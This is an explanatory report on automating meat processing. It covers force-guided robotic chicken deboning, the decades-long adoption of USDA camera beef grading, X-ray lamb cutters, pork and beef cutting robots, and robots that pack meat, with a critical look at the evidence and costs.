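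Hu told ASME that the camera system can predict the position of the shoulder joint to within a few millimetres. The gap between the bones is only a few millimetres wide, so a robot that follows its plan exactly will often hit bone. It needs some way to detect this and change its path.

### A knife that responds to force

Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the robot a planned knife path and trained a small neural network to correct that path based on the force on the blade.

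The plan comes from the 2012 prediction method. Software places a few waypoints around the estimated joint and joins them into a smooth path that sets both the position and the angle of the knife. At each moment the network receives the knife's current position and angle, the next point on the plan, the force on the knife in three directions, and the correction it has made so far. Its output changes that correction:

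new correction = old correction + (scaling factor × network output)

next knife target = next point on the plan + new correction

Software limits the correction so that the knife cannot swing wildly. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score which ones worked. The score was higher when the knife stayed out of bone and lower when corrections were large, so the best strategy was to follow the plan and depart from it only when necessary.

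Training the network takes far more cuts than anyone could make on real chickens. Each shoulder allows one attempt, and nobody knows exactly where its bones are. The team wrote a simulator that models the shoulder as two balls of bone in a block of meat. It treats both materials as clouds of particles that can deform and split, with the bone eight times as stiff as the meat. The network is tiny, with two layers of 64 units each, and the team trained it on a single consumer graphics card.

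The simulated forces rise and fall in roughly the right places, but their size is unrealistic. To keep the network from relying on exact values, the team scaled every force reading to between 0 and 1 and rounded it to the nearest tenth, both in the simulator and on the robot. They also added random errors to the knife's position during training. They then ran the network on a real robot arm with no further training.

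Before using real chickens, the team built a model shoulder from clay and Kinetic Sand, a mouldable play sand. Two clay balls, each 42 millimetres across, served as the bones and sat 8 millimetres apart inside the sand. The researchers moved the pair by up to 10 millimetres from its expected position, more than the width of the gap. They rejected Play-Doh for the bones because it was almost as easy to cut as the sand.

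They also tried to adapt RoboNinja, an existing system for cutting the flesh from avocados and similar fruit, but it failed on the clay shoulder. RoboNinja finds the stone by bumping into it, which doesn't harm an avocado but breaks a chicken bone.

For the physical test, the researchers fixed chickens to a cone clamped to a table. The results table gives the share of cuts that left the bone intact. In simulation, they counted a cut as clean even if the knife touched bone, as long as the contact lasted only one time step.

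| Test | Plan only | Correction without force readings | Correction with force readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 50 cuts | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Clay model, 20 cuts | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Real shoulders | 10% | Not reported | 50% |
| Real shoulders, fragments under 0.05 g | 20% | Not reported | 70% |

The force readings helped. On the clay model, a network that could correct the cutting path but had no force readings did less than half as well as one that had them. A machine that measures only the outside of the bird gets no force readings during the cut.

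The success rate fell from 75 per cent on clay to 50 per cent on chicken. One likely reason is that real bones are not spheres, and Yang and colleagues list more accurate bone shapes as an improvement they want to make. On average, the knife cut off 0.34 grams of bone with the plan alone and 0.12 grams with corrections. Half of the corrected cuts left no fragment, so the failed half averaged about 0.24 grams each.

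The paper does not report how many real shoulders were used. All the reported rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which would fit ten cuts per method. If so, the number of clean cuts rose from one to five, and some of that improvement could be luck. The method also did better on clay and in simulation, where there were more cuts, so it probably does help, but by an uncertain amount.

### What a plant would need

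Thirty per cent of the corrected cuts on real shoulders left a fragment of 0.05 grams or more. At one cut per bird, a plant that processes 300,000 birds a day would have such fragments in 90,000 of them. If only 1 per cent of cuts failed in this way, the plant would still have 3,000 a day to catch. Human cutters also hit bone, and trimmers remove some of the damage, so the robot only needs to do about as well as the plant's own crew. Yang and colleagues did not test a human cutter on the same task, so their results do not show how far the robot has to go.

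They do not report the speed of the cut either. On a line running at 40 birds a minute, a bird passes every 1.5 seconds. Robots that took six seconds per bird could still keep up if the plant installed four in a row, just as several people now share the cut. Slow robots would make automation more expensive but would not rule it out.

A robot that only cuts shoulders can lose less meat than a complete deboning machine before it stops saving money, because people still have to pull and trim the meat. Suppose it replaces four cutters on that 40-bird line for one shift. At the wages and prices assumed earlier, the plant saves about $316,000 a year in labour, and the line's breast meat is worth $21 million a year. Even before counting the cost of the robots, the plant comes out ahead only if the switch reduces the meat recovered by less than 1.5 per cent, or 0.4 ounces a bird. Georgia Tech's aim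 of matching or beating people on yield is therefore close to essential for the robot to make commercial sense. If the robot recovered an extra 1 per cent of the breast meat, the plant would gain another $210,000 a year.

The October 2025 paper appears to be the latest published test, on real chicken shoulders, of a knife controlled by machine learning. The four-year grant for the wider project was announced in March 2023 and should run out in early 2027. A six-month plant trial would have had to start by about autumn 2026 to finish by then.

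## Grading beef with cameras

Grading beef with a camera is easier than deboning with a robot. The camera photographs the meat and estimates its quality without cutting it, so a wrong reading doesn't damage the meat. Even so, work on the first prototype began in 1980, and American plants did not use cameras for official grades until 2009.

### What a grade is worth

The Agricultural Marketing Service, a branch of USDA, grades beef for packers (companies that slaughter cattle and sell the beef) that pay for it. Grading is voluntary and separate from FSIS's compulsory health inspection. In fiscal 2025 the Agricultural Marketing Service graded 94 per cent of the steers and heifers slaughtered commercially in the United States, according to USDA's annual summary, *Quality Assessment Division*.

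The quality grade predicts how good the beef will be to eat. For young cattle it depends mainly on marbling, the white flecks of fat inside the muscle. Graders score marbling in points, with Select starting at 300, Choice at 400 and Prime at 700. A separate yield grade, from 1 to 5, estimates how much lean meat the carcass will give.

Tom Vilsack, then the agriculture secretary, said a Prime carcass was worth hundreds of dollars more on average than an ungraded one, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Camera technology helps packing plants grade beef*. Some brands set their own thresholds, such as Certified Angus Beef, which takes only carcasses that score at least 500. Grades also affect what packers pay for cattle, so a few points near a threshold matter to ranchers as well as packers.

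### What the camera measures

A plant employee cuts into each chilled side between the twelfth and thirteenth ribs to expose a cross-section of the ribeye muscle. An operator places the camera over the cut, and software separates lean from fat. Once the software has found the muscle's outline, it can easily calculate the ribeye's area.

Marbling is harder for cameras to grade. Early systems measured only the amount of fat in the muscle, and their results correlated weakly with experts' scores, according to Woerner and Belk (2017), in *History of Instrument Assessment of Beef*, written for the main American cattle producers' association. Experts also consider the size and spread of the flecks and the colour of the meat. The software therefore had to imitate a human judgement, with no physical measurement to check its results against.

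The yield grade has an explicit formula:

yield grade = 2.50 + (2.0 × fat thickness) + (0.20 × internal fat) + (0.0038 × carcass weight) − (0.32 × ribeye area)

A 900-pound carcass with fat half an inch thick, internal fat equal to 2.5 per cent of carcass weight and a 14-square-inch ribeye has a yield grade of 2.94. If the camera overestimates the ribeye by one square inch, the grade falls to 2.62.

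A camera image of one cut surface doesn't show how fat covers the rest of the carcass, or where removing the hide has torn some of it away. In a 1996 study that Woerner and Belk describe, camera measurements alone explained 55 per cent of the variation in how much trimmed beef each carcass yielded. The figure rose to 75 per cent when experts judged the fat and the camera measured the muscle. Researchers therefore proposed using cameras to assist graders instead of replacing them.

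### From prototype to approval

In 1978 Congress's auditors reported that grading varied across the country and recommended research on grading instruments. USDA brought in NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which identified ultrasound and video as the most promising methods. In 1980 USDA gave Kansas State University a contract to build a video prototype. By 1983 the prototype could explain 89 per cent of the variation in the percentage of lean meat in a section of ribs.

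At a meeting with USDA in 1984, industry representatives decided they wanted a device that could assess a carcass before it was chilled or cut at the ribs. They thought ultrasound had the best chance of working, and American work on video grading stopped for about a decade. Ultrasound proved useful for choosing breeding cattle, but not for grading carcasses at line speed. In a test published in 2000, ultrasound measurements of carcasses with the hide still on explained only 31 per cent of the variation in meat yield.

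A national plan in 1994 made video the first priority again. In studies published in 2003, measurements from two commercial cameras accounted for 88 and 94 per cent of the variation in ribeye area. USDA issued performance standards for ribeye area in 2003, yield grade in 2005 and marbling in 2006. It approved two systems for marbling in 2006 and the first for yield grade in 2007.

### The accuracy test

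The current test grew out of those standards. Under USDA's *Instrument Approval Process* (2024), a manufacturer submits two identical instruments. Three USDA experts score each carcass independently, and their average counts as the correct answer. USDA leaves out any carcass on which one expert's score differs from the average by 50 points or more, so the test excludes some of the carcasses that are hardest to score.

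The instrument first measures at least 200 stationary sides three times each. For 95 per cent of the sides, all three readings must fall within 20 points of their average. The instrument then runs at normal line speed in at least two plants in different regions, with at least 1,000 test carcasses in each. The manufacturer can tune its software with the experts' scores for a second set of carcasses, but not with the scores for the test set.

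| Measure at line speed | Limit on average error | Limit on individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marbling score | 10 points | Standard deviation of 35 points |
| Ribeye area | None | 95% within 2 square inches; standard deviation of 1 square inch |
| Fat thickness | 0.05 inches | 95% within 0.1 inches |
| Yield grade | None | 95% within 0.5; standard deviation of 0.25 |

These limits still allow a fair number of wrong grades near the thresholds. Suppose a camera only just meets the marbling limit and its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. If a carcass should score 420, the camera would score it below 400 about 28 per cent of the time and grade it Select instead of Choice. An error of one square inch in ribeye area changes the yield grade by 0.32, so a camera that only just met the ribeye limit would probably fail the yield-grade limit.

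### Two human standards

The two marbling cameras approved in 2006 agreed well with USDA's expert panel, but in the plants they gave lower scores than USDA's graders did. The gap was large enough to stop packers from adopting the cameras, according to Beef Research's *Relationships of USDA Camera Based Quality Grades to Beef Palatability*, a summary of an industry-backed study. USDA compared grades on more than 400,000 carcasses before resolving the discrepancy.

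USDA settled its disagreement with the industry by lowering the camera scores a carcass needed for each grade. In July 2013 the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, described how this happened. USDA first set the thresholds at 695 for Prime, 395 for Choice and 295 for Select. The industry objected and proposed lower thresholds based on its own data. USDA commissioned another study, but its graders saw the camera's score before giving their own, which could have biased the result. The final thresholds were 638, 381 and 283.

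A 2008 USDA report had estimated that keeping the original lines would cost $14.33 a carcass, or about $375 million a year. The Inspector General did not decide which lines were right, but warned that if the original lines were right, consumers might be overpaying by that much.

In the study that Beef Research summarises, trained tasters rated steaks from 718 carcasses to test the new lines. The camera's marbling score explained 61 per cent of the variation in their overall ratings. Human marbling scores explained 34 per cent in a 1984 study, although the cattle and the tasters were different. The old and new lines separated good steaks from worse ones about equally well. These results support using the camera to sort beef, but they do not settle how much beef should qualify as Prime.

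Official camera grading began in September 2009. In 2011 ten plants used it, and they handled about 40 per cent of the carcasses USDA graded each day.

### Who decides the grade

In the ordinary programme, a USDA grader still looks at every carcass and can overrule the camera. The grader also judges features the camera cannot, such as the animal's maturity. At first, graders could change a marbling score only if they thought it was off by at least 100 points, the full width of the Select grade. Many told the Inspector General that this frustrated them.

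USDA cut the tolerance to 40 points in 2015 and tracked the results at ten plants for six months. Yates and Horne (2016), in *Post Implementation Override Study*, found that graders changed 0.94 per cent of about 4.4 million camera grades. More than four-fifths of the changes were downgrades, most often from Choice to Select.

This is good evidence that graders rarely saw a large error that affected the grade. It does not measure how often the camera and an independent grader would agree, because the graders knew the camera's score and had to let smaller differences stand. In an earlier pilot, graders made changes on 5.3 per cent of 7,685 carcasses. In the larger study the rate of changes halved over the six months, and Yates and Horne thought graders had been more active at the start because they knew USDA was watching. Some plants had almost no upgrades. Since the cameras' daily calibration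 readings did not explain the overrides, much of the variation probably came from the graders.

Plants still had an incentive to push for higher grades after cameras were introduced. The Inspector General found that some plants photographed the same carcass repeatedly, hoping for a better score, until USDA limited repeats to three. Others used the camera to show that a carcass was Choice, then asked a human grader to score it again for Certified Angus Beef. A USDA official estimated that this got 2 to 3 per cent more carcasses into the programme. One camera read 20 points high for several months and went uncorrected because the error was within tolerance.

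The American Meat Science Association reviewed the evidence in response to the audit. It concluded that cameras were much more consistent than graders working by eye and reduced the differences between plants, according to The National Provisioner's *Review of Instrument Augmented Assessment of USDA Beef Carcass Quality Grades Paper* (2014).

USDA is now trying out a larger change, under which a certified plant employee can apply the official grade with an approved camera while a USDA grader checks a sample. The current rules (USDA, 2026) took effect in May. At a plant that kills more than 2,200 cattle a shift, the normal sample is 200 carcasses, and the plant passes with up to 11 defects. Marbling errors of less than 50 points past a grade line do not count, and those of 50 or 60 points count as half a defect. If a plant fails a normal check and then a stricter one, USDA graders take over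 grading for a week. Seven plants took part in the trial in fiscal 2025. USDA had first issued rules for such a programme by 2020, so this change has been slow to spread too.

### Smaller cameras for smaller plants

By December 2023 technology did or assisted about 60 per cent of beef grading, according to Bucky Gwartney, a USDA marketing specialist quoted in The Cattle Site's *USDA brings technology to beef grading* (2023). Small plants largely went without it. Ed Greiman, general manager of Upper Iowa Beef, told Western Livestock Journal that a large fixed camera was not feasible for his plant, which kills 480 cattle a day.

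USDA approved three more instruments in August 2025, bringing the total to five (USDA 2025). One runs on a Google Pixel 7a phone and can predict only marbling. Another comes from MEQ, whose equipment Greiman's staff had been testing against the USDA grader's results.

Very small plants can now get beef graded without a grader on site. Staff photograph the cut ribeye and send the images to USDA, where a human grader assigns the grade, usually within a day. USDA began testing this in 2023 and made it permanent in January 2025. By June 2026, 88 plants in 32 states had registered, according to USDA (2026). That is fast growth for a grading programme, but many of the plants are tiny, and the figures don't include how many carcasses they send.

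Packers can also use cameras for their own records without USDA approving the results. Boykin, Eastwood and colleagues (2017) collected camera data on 4.5 million carcasses from 18 plants in 2016. According to Meat+Poultry's *Meat perspectives beef instrument grading*, some plants that collected such data still left the official grade to USDA graders. Sellers promise more from cameras that guide a blade. Tønnesen, for example, says these cameras improve yields and reduce waste, but gives no measurements of either.

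### Why it took decades

About ten of the 29 years before official use were spent trying ultrasound instead of video. Another twelve passed between the return to video and the marbling standard, and the dispute over grade lines took three more. Photographing a ribeye was easy from the start, but it took much longer to agree on what the camera should report and who should trust its results.

An official grade works only if buyers and sellers both accept it. The packer owns and operates the camera, and the rancher selling the cattle cannot easily check the reading. In 1990, an industry committee drew up requirements for an instrument that was accurate, tamper-proof and quick to recalibrate. At a national meeting in 2007, after USDA had approved the first marbling cameras, industry representatives still thought the most important task was to raise confidence in the instruments they had.

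USDA's approval rules protect that confidence but slow improvements. Each camera model needs its own trial, and its installation in each plant must follow a separate procedure. An instrument counts as new after any change to its hardware or software that could affect a predicted measurement. A manufacturer that retrained its software on better images would therefore probably have to repeat the two-plant trial, even if the camera stayed the same.

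The labour saving was also small. In fiscal 2025 USDA took in about $30 million for all its meat grading and certification, and it graded 20.7 billion pounds of beef. Even if all of that money came from beef, grading cost only about $1.30 for a 900-pound carcass. The disputed change in grade lines was worth $14.33 a carcass, roughly eleven times as much. Packers therefore had far more reason to care about where the cameras' grade lines were set than about saving on graders.

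The grading standard may have to change because more cattle now grade Prime. In 2026 Prime beef exceeded 17 per cent of graded cattle in five of six weeks, according to RFD-TV's *Rising Prime Beef Production Drives USDA Grading Review*, and USDA has asked for comments on updating the grades. Gwartney said in 2023 that USDA's reference photographs did not cover the two highest marbling scores. He wanted instruments to measure the percentage of fat directly at that end of the scale, which would give cameras a use beyond reproducing human graders' judgements.

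## Robots that cut red meat and robots that pack it

Engineers have also used images to steer blades, which is riskier than grading because a wrong cut can't be undone. Lamb plants have done this for more than a decade, and pork plants can choose from many machines. Beef plants started more recently, with a few straight cuts.

### From X-ray to blade

Boning rooms first cut a lamb carcass into the forequarter, the middle and the hind legs. The cut behind the shoulder has to pass between two particular ribs, because customers order a fixed number of ribs in each piece. Engineers at Scott Technology, an automation company in Dunedin, New Zealand, could not locate the bones accurately enough from the outside of the carcass, so they used X-rays.

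*X-ray Imaging Delivers a Better Cut* (Hardin, 2011) describes a system in which the carcass hangs by its hind legs from a chain and passes twice between an X-ray tube and a detector about two metres long, producing two images from different angles. Software finds the same bone in both images and uses the difference between them to calculate its position in three dimensions, much as a person judges distance with two eyes.

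Counting the ribs is the difficult part. Most lambs have 13 pairs, but a significant number have 12 or 14, and a few have more on one side than the other. The software therefore has to find every rib, including the first, which is thin and lies among the shoulder blade and heavy muscle. It uses the other ribs to estimate where the first should be and reduces that patch of the image to 100 numbers describing features such as shape and edge strength. A support vector machine, a program that learns from examples how to classify things, then determines whether the patch contains a rib. Scott's engineers trained it on thousands of carcasses.

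Once the software has found the right rib, it traces the rib's edge in both images, combines the two tracings into a three-dimensional curve and fits a plane to it. The plane sets the height and angle of the cut, and circular knives move to match. The machine takes a new carcass every six seconds, or 600 an hour. The system counts the ribs correctly 98 per cent of the time, which leaves about 12 wrong counts an hour at full speed.

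The machine adapts to each carcass, but only before the cut begins. Nothing corrects the knives once they are in the meat.

Scott's newer machines use dual-energy X-ray, or DEXA, which can also estimate how much of the carcass is lean. Another refinement, CT scanning, combines X-ray images from all around an object into a three-dimensional picture of the inside, but the scanners are expensive to install and run.

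### What the lamb cutter earned

The best evidence on the lamb machine's value is *LEAP III Ovine X-ray Primal Cutting System, Ex-post Review* (Green, Bryan and Fischer, 2013), a study for Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry research body that had helped develop the machine. Green, Bryan and Fischer measured three days of cutting by hand and three days by machine at a large Australian plant. On the machine days they sampled 2,748 of 14,030 carcasses.

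The investment was A$2.69 million. Green and colleagues put the net gain at A$1.32 to A$1.49 a carcass, enough to repay the investment in about a year and a half at the plant's volume of roughly 1.3 million carcasses a year. Most of the gain was extra saleable meat. Workers with bandsaws had often cut through ribs instead of between them, and the saws turned about 20 grams of each carcass into dust.

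With the robot, the plant needed three fewer people, which saved 19 cents a carcass. *Robotics and sensing technologies in red meat processing* (Aly, Low and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 estimate that Australian plants spend about A$22.40 on labour for each sheep or lamb. On those figures, a successful robot cut labour costs by less than 1 per cent.

The gain was also about 22 per cent below the forecast. The forecast had assumed a curved cut near the hip that the plant was not yet making, and the plant had set the leg cut to suit its customers. After installation, saw blades broke, so the plant changed the type of blade. The machine that pulled off hides, much earlier on the line, had also been stretching one side of each carcass, so the ribs no longer lined up. The cutter went through at the wrong rib on one side until the plant changed how it removed hides.

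Payback time depends on how many animals a plant processes. Scott Automation, the company's equipment brand, advertises a payback of 16 months for a plant handling 750,000 carcasses a year. That is slightly faster than Green and colleagues found at nearly twice the volume, so the advertised figure must be based on a larger gain per carcass. Even on the advertised figures, a plant processing 250,000 lambs a year would take four years to recover the cost.

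Adoption has been steady but slow. Hardin wrote in 2011 that several New Zealand plants ran the machine, but Green and colleagues counted only two installations in 2013, one in each country. Later buyers often ordered several machines together:

- Thomas Foods, a large Australian processor, ordered a $10 million boning system, according to Scott Technology's *Meat Industry Contract Win for Scott* (2021).
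- Silver Fern Farms ordered a fully automated system for its Finegand plant in New Zealand, which the company expected by late 2023. With earlier stand-alone machines for other sites, the cost came to about $13 million, according to the NZ Herald.
- JBS, Australia's largest meat processor, ordered a cutter for its plant at Cobram that handles 600 carcasses an hour. It was due by late 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI-linked technology secures big contracts*.

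Scott's chief executive, Mike Christman, described the 2025 contracts as "shop windows" for other processors, 14 years after Hardin's article.

The machines are only part of the cost of automating a plant. Scott Automation says that 40 per cent of a $10 million project at ANZCO's Rangitikei plant in New Zealand went to local firms for installation and other work.

Scott also tried to automate cutting the hind legs off the pelvis, which requires the knife to follow the curved surface of the bone around the joint. Its robot used a force sensor to guide the knife, but it left too much meat behind and Scott did not put it on sale. Mayekawa, a Japanese equipment maker, then worked on the same cut with Meat & Livestock Australia, but their work had produced no machine by 2023.

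Aly and colleagues reviewed cutting robots across the industry. The table gives some of them, with what guided the blade.

| Task | Guided by | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamb: cut the carcass into three | X-ray | On sale |
| Lamb: divide the forequarter | 3D camera | On sale |
| Lamb: take the legs off the pelvis | Force sensor | Experimental |
| Pork: pull out the ribs | 3D camera | On sale |
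| Pork: bone the leg (Mayekawa) | X-ray | On sale |
| Pork: bone the leg (research robot) | Force sensor | Experimental |
| Beef: saw across the ribs | X-ray and cameras | On sale |
| Beef: cut a side into quarters | Force sensor and camera | Experimental |
| Beef: separate two leg muscles | Force sensor and camera | Experimental |

None of the commercial machines in the review used force sensing to steer the blade. An image taken beforehand is enough to guide a straight cut whose position the bones determine, but not a cut where the meat moves under the knife and the blade has to stay against a bone. In the last experiment in the table, one robot pulled the muscles apart while another cut along the seam between them, but the knife met unexpected resistance and could not finish the cut.

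### Pork lines in Denmark, Japan and Iowa

Pork is the exception, since machines bone pig legs commercially with only an X-ray to guide them. Aly and colleagues say this is because pigs vary less in anatomy than cattle or sheep, and because their fat is softer, as more of it is unsaturated. Once a knife has opened a path along the bone, the muscle comes away easily.

Mayekawa's Hamdas-RX uses this property. It X-rays the leg, finds where connective tissue holds the muscle to the bone, cuts along that path and strips off the meat. Springs on both sides of the knife let it shift sideways when it meets bone, so it doesn't jam in narrow places. The springs serve a similar purpose to the correction that Georgia Tech's neural network learned to make on chicken shoulders. Mayekawa also makes the Wandas-RX, which bones shoulders.

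The Danish manufacturer Frontmatec sells machines for most of the later steps. Its rib puller builds a digital model of the carcass from camera images and moves a cutting tool along the curve of the ribs. Its belly trimmer has two robot arms with water jets, and the trimmer's software draws on more than 300,000 measurements of pork bellies. A third machine scans a loin with ultrasound to find where the fat ends, then pushes it past a row of small blades, each set to its own height.

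Smithfield Foods, the largest American pork processor, began installing automated rib pullers several years before the Wall Street Journal described them in Thomas's 2024 article *Meet the Robots Slicing Your Barbecue Ribs*. One at its plant in Denison, Iowa, ran eight hours a day. Company officials said the machines left less meat on the bone and spared workers a physically demanding job, but the article does not include the number of machines or the amount of extra meat they recovered.

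Keller Watts, Smithfield's chief business officer, said the company wanted automation of all kinds to help it move about 500 people a year into other jobs. That is about 1.4 per cent of Smithfield's roughly 35,000 American employees. At that pace, reassigning a fifth of them would take 14 years.

### Why beef lags

Beef plants have more to gain from accurate cutting than lamb plants do. *Leap4Beef* (Taylor, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) estimated that automated boning would be worth A$29 to A$65 a head, roughly 20 to 50 times what the lamb cutter earned per carcass. The paper was explaining why an Australian programme to build such a system had not yet produced one.

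Meat & Livestock Australia and the beef processor Teys began the programme in 2018, hoping to repeat the success with lamb. It had up to A$32.4 million in funding over five years, according to Food Processing's *Beef boning robot could reduce costs for red meat processors*. Teys invited bids from automation companies around the world, many of them experienced in pork, poultry and seafood, but only Scott responded. In November 2021 Scott signed an A$18 million contract to design, build and commission the system (Kennedy 2021, *Scott Technology signs $18.9m deal for world-first automated beef-boning system*).

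The plan was to build a separate module for each of the 12 main cuts on a side of beef, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. To meet the contract's deadlines, Scott instead settled early on a CT scanner and a robot-driven bandsaw. The middle of the carcass, around the loin, held 84 per cent of the value, but the robot could not reach it with a bandsaw until the brisket, flank, ribs, leg and shoulder were removed. The engineers therefore started with the cuts that were worth least.

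The saw also needed a straight spine, but a beef spine is stiff, curved and slightly twisted. Scott spent a long time designing clamps to straighten it. The clamps then degraded the CT images, which showed the backbone clearly but blurred the boundary between rib and meat in the middle of the side. Taylor and colleagues describe another way of removing the backbone that needed no straightening and perhaps no CT scanner, but nobody tested it in the programme.

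Teys gave up leading the work but continued to help with testing. It said that beef processors are good at adopting machines they have seen working elsewhere but bad at funding repeated failures. If most processors behave this way, each waits for another to go first. Taylor and colleagues blamed the contract more than the technology, but two of them worked for Teys, so they were partly judging their own programme. The lamb machines had also gone through many versions over several years before buyers trusted them.

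Beef is harder to engineer for than lamb was because carcasses vary widely in size and customers want a variety of cuts. Fat thickness also varies, and Aly and colleagues report a range of 2 to 75 millimetres on strip loins of about the same length. The adjustable-blade trimmer that works on pork loins failed when researchers tried it on beef.

Beef also has few large plants to share the cost of development. McCrorie and Maunsell (2024), in *LEAP 4 Beef Automated Cutting Systems*, estimated that a gain of A$29 a head would be worth up to A$10 million a year to a high-volume plant. The A$32.4 million budget is more than three times that annual gain, so the investment makes sense only if several plants buy the result. But the programme's return estimates were for one Teys plant at Rockhampton, and the single fixed system the programme moved towards would not fit existing plants that cut in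 a different order.

McCrorie and Maunsell, who work for Scott, reported on a much smaller follow-up in May 2024. Workers loaded short loins by hand into a robot cell at a JBS plant, and the robot sawed off the backbone along a straight line calculated from camera images. A neural network found the line more accurately than conventional image software, but the cuts were still less accurate than those workers usually made. Cutting one millimetre closer to the bone than a worker does would be worth 72 Australian cents on the simplest type of strip loin. McCrorie and Maunsell proposed adding more sensors next.

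### Four straight cuts on a beef side

A more modest beef robot has worked. Scribing is the first step in breaking down a side. A worker with a powered saw cuts through bone at set places to guide the boners. The job is skilled and dangerous. At Kilcoy, north of Brisbane, a system from Intelligent Robotics now makes four scribing cuts on each chilled side, two across the spine and two across the ribs. A 3D camera photographs the side, software trained to recognise the cutting points sets the lines, and two robot arms make the cuts.

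*KPC Scribing Project* (Ali 2025) reports that the cuts fell within 1.5 millimetres of the target on average, against a goal of 5, at the plant's normal line speed. Greenleaf Enterprises, the consultancy that reviewed the lamb cutter, audited the accuracy and throughput. The system ran for more than 96 per cent of the time. That leaves up to about 19 minutes of downtime in an eight-hour shift, so the plant probably still needs people who can scribe by hand.

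By 2025 the robot had been in production for two years and had processed more than a million head of cattle, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Beef Scribing Technology*, from the Australian Meat Processor Corporation (AMPC). AMPC is another industry research body and supported the project. Its lessons from the project include ease of use, simple maintenance and remote support, as well as accurate scanning.

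Beef Central's *AI-driven beef scribing tech trialled at two processing plants* (2026) includes comments from both customers. Jiah Falcke of Kilcoy's parent company said the system cut more than 90 per cent of carcasses to within millimetres of the target line and that the company was investing in more robots. Australian Meat Group was nine months into an 18-month trial of a second system at Cootamundra, and its managing director, Gilbert Cabral, called the early yield results encouraging. An outside cost-benefit study found that the Kilcoy machine would pay for itself as fast as planned, but the article gives no amounts.

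American beef plants have also automated cuts through bone. Thomas reported that Cargill had automated the saws that take the spine off the ribs at its plant in Dodge City, Kansas, which handles about 6,000 cattle a day.

Scott seems to expect people to go on cutting meat. Scott Technology's *Scott Targets NZ$165m in Protein Revenue by FY30* (2026) describes a plan to more than double the company's annual revenue from the meat industry, from NZ$69.4 million in 2025. A substantial part of the plan is to sell more BladeStop safety bandsaws, which people operate.

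### A cell instead of a line

All of these machines have to keep up with a moving line. RoBUTCHER, a research project funded by the European Union, tried to replace the line with separate fenced cells. In each cell, two robot arms and a motorised carcass holder would work on one pig at a time. A plant could add cells to raise output, and a breakdown in one would not stop the others.

The project also reversed the usual order of gutting, chilling and cutting. In the cell, the robots would take off the legs and shoulders while the carcass was still warm and remove the organs afterwards.

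*Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (Takács, Mason and colleagues, 2023) describes how the cell plans a cut. One arm moves a camera to fixed positions around the carcass, and software builds a three-dimensional model from the images. Neural networks, which the developers trained using CT scans of pigs and recordings of expert butchers, choose where to grip and where to cut. A person wearing virtual-reality glasses then inspects the proposed cuts on the three-dimensional model and can accept them, ask for new images or draw a different cut for the robot to follow. The person never enters the cell while it is running, but at that stage of development a person still had to approve each plan.

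Wet meat was also hard to hold. *Image-Processing Based Methods to Improve the Robustness of Robotic Gripping* (Takács, Nagyné Elek and Haidegger, 2023) describes a small camera built into the project's gripper. The fingers press the meat against a lens, and software tracks how a patch about two centimetres wide moves between frames. If the patch slides lengthwise, the meat is slipping, and the gripper can tighten or send a warning. If the patch only turns, the gripper does nothing.

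Aly and colleagues rated RoBUTCHER at 7 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, the highest of the experimental systems they reviewed. It had done well in laboratory and pilot tests but was not on sale in 2023. Certification was another obstacle. Takács, Mason and colleagues found no safety standard written for robots that cut up carcasses, so the developers had to work from general rules for industrial machinery. Other engineers could reuse the project's published results without adopting the whole cell, including the gripper, a knife that senses its depth in the meat and the method for approving cuts in virtual reality.

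### Picking up chops

At the other end of the plant, workers pick up pieces of meat and lay them in trays. A robot doing this job doesn't have to find a hidden bone, but each piece has a different shape, bends when lifted and may be lying at any angle.

Engineers have worked on robots that pack meat for a long time. *Robotics for meat processing*, an early account of robots for lamb and sheep plants, lists packing bagged pieces among the jobs that developers had tried, or were about to try, in working export plants. A bag gives the robot a drier surface to hold and keeps the meat clean.

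Bare meat is harder for robots to pick up than packaged meat. In *Pose estimation and bin picking for deformable products*, Joffe, Walker and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 514 labelled images to choose where a suction cup should touch a whole chicken lying in a bin. The robot lifted the bird in 64 of 75 attempts, or 85 per cent. It did best with birds lying breast up and worst with birds on their sides, because a wing often broke the suction cup's seal.

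The robot then had to turn each bird to a standard position. One network, trained on photographs that the team collected automatically, was accurate on laboratory images of new birds but succeeded only 32 per cent of the time on the working robot. A second network, trained on computer-drawn chickens with random colours and backgrounds, succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the robot.

Other companies concentrated on the robot's hand. Soft Robotics, which grew out of a Harvard laboratory, sold grippers with flexible, air-driven fingers to food manufacturers, and Tyson's venture fund invested in it. In 2024 Soft Robotics sold the gripper business to the German company Schmalz and continued as Oxipital AI, which makes camera systems for inspecting food. Aly and colleagues thought fingers that mould to an object were ideal for grasping meat, but worried about hygiene and the small loads such fingers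 could lift. Even with soft fingers, the robot still has to recognise the piece and decide where to grip it.

Chef Robotics, an American company whose robots portion food into trays, announced in April 2026 that the robots could now pack meat. According to The National Provisioner's *Chef Robotics expands into meatpacking with tray assembly automation* (2026), they handle raw, frozen and cooked pieces, including steaks, pork loin fillets, chicken breasts, lamb chops and sausages. A camera system detects each piece's position and orientation in the pan, and software chooses the grip. The arm turns the piece as it moves it to the tray, for instance so that every chop lies at 90 degrees, and places it a fixed distance from the tray's centre.

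Chef trains its software on food from customers' production lines, while developers of general-purpose robot models aim to cover many kinds of work. Training on real production should reduce the gap between laboratory and plant that Joffe and colleagues ran into. Chef says its robots have completed 100 million servings at more than a dozen facilities in the United States, Canada and Europe, according to Automation World. That averages less than 8 million servings per facility to date, while a large American chicken plant slaughters about 60 million birds a year. The servings also include foods that are easier to handle than raw meat.

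All of these figures come from Chef. When it announced the meat application, it quoted no customer and gave no speed, error rate or price. Outside evidence that the robots can pack meat through a whole shift, comparable to the audit at Kilcoy, would make the claim much stronger.

### What a dropped chop costs

Mistakes matter less in packing than in cutting. A cutting robot has one attempt, and its errors cost money on every carcass. A packing robot that fails to lift a piece can try again, and a worker can straighten a chop that lands crooked in the tray. Joffe and colleagues measured a 15 per cent failure rate, which a second attempt would reduce to about 2 per cent if the two attempts were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a bird lying on its side is still on its side the second time.

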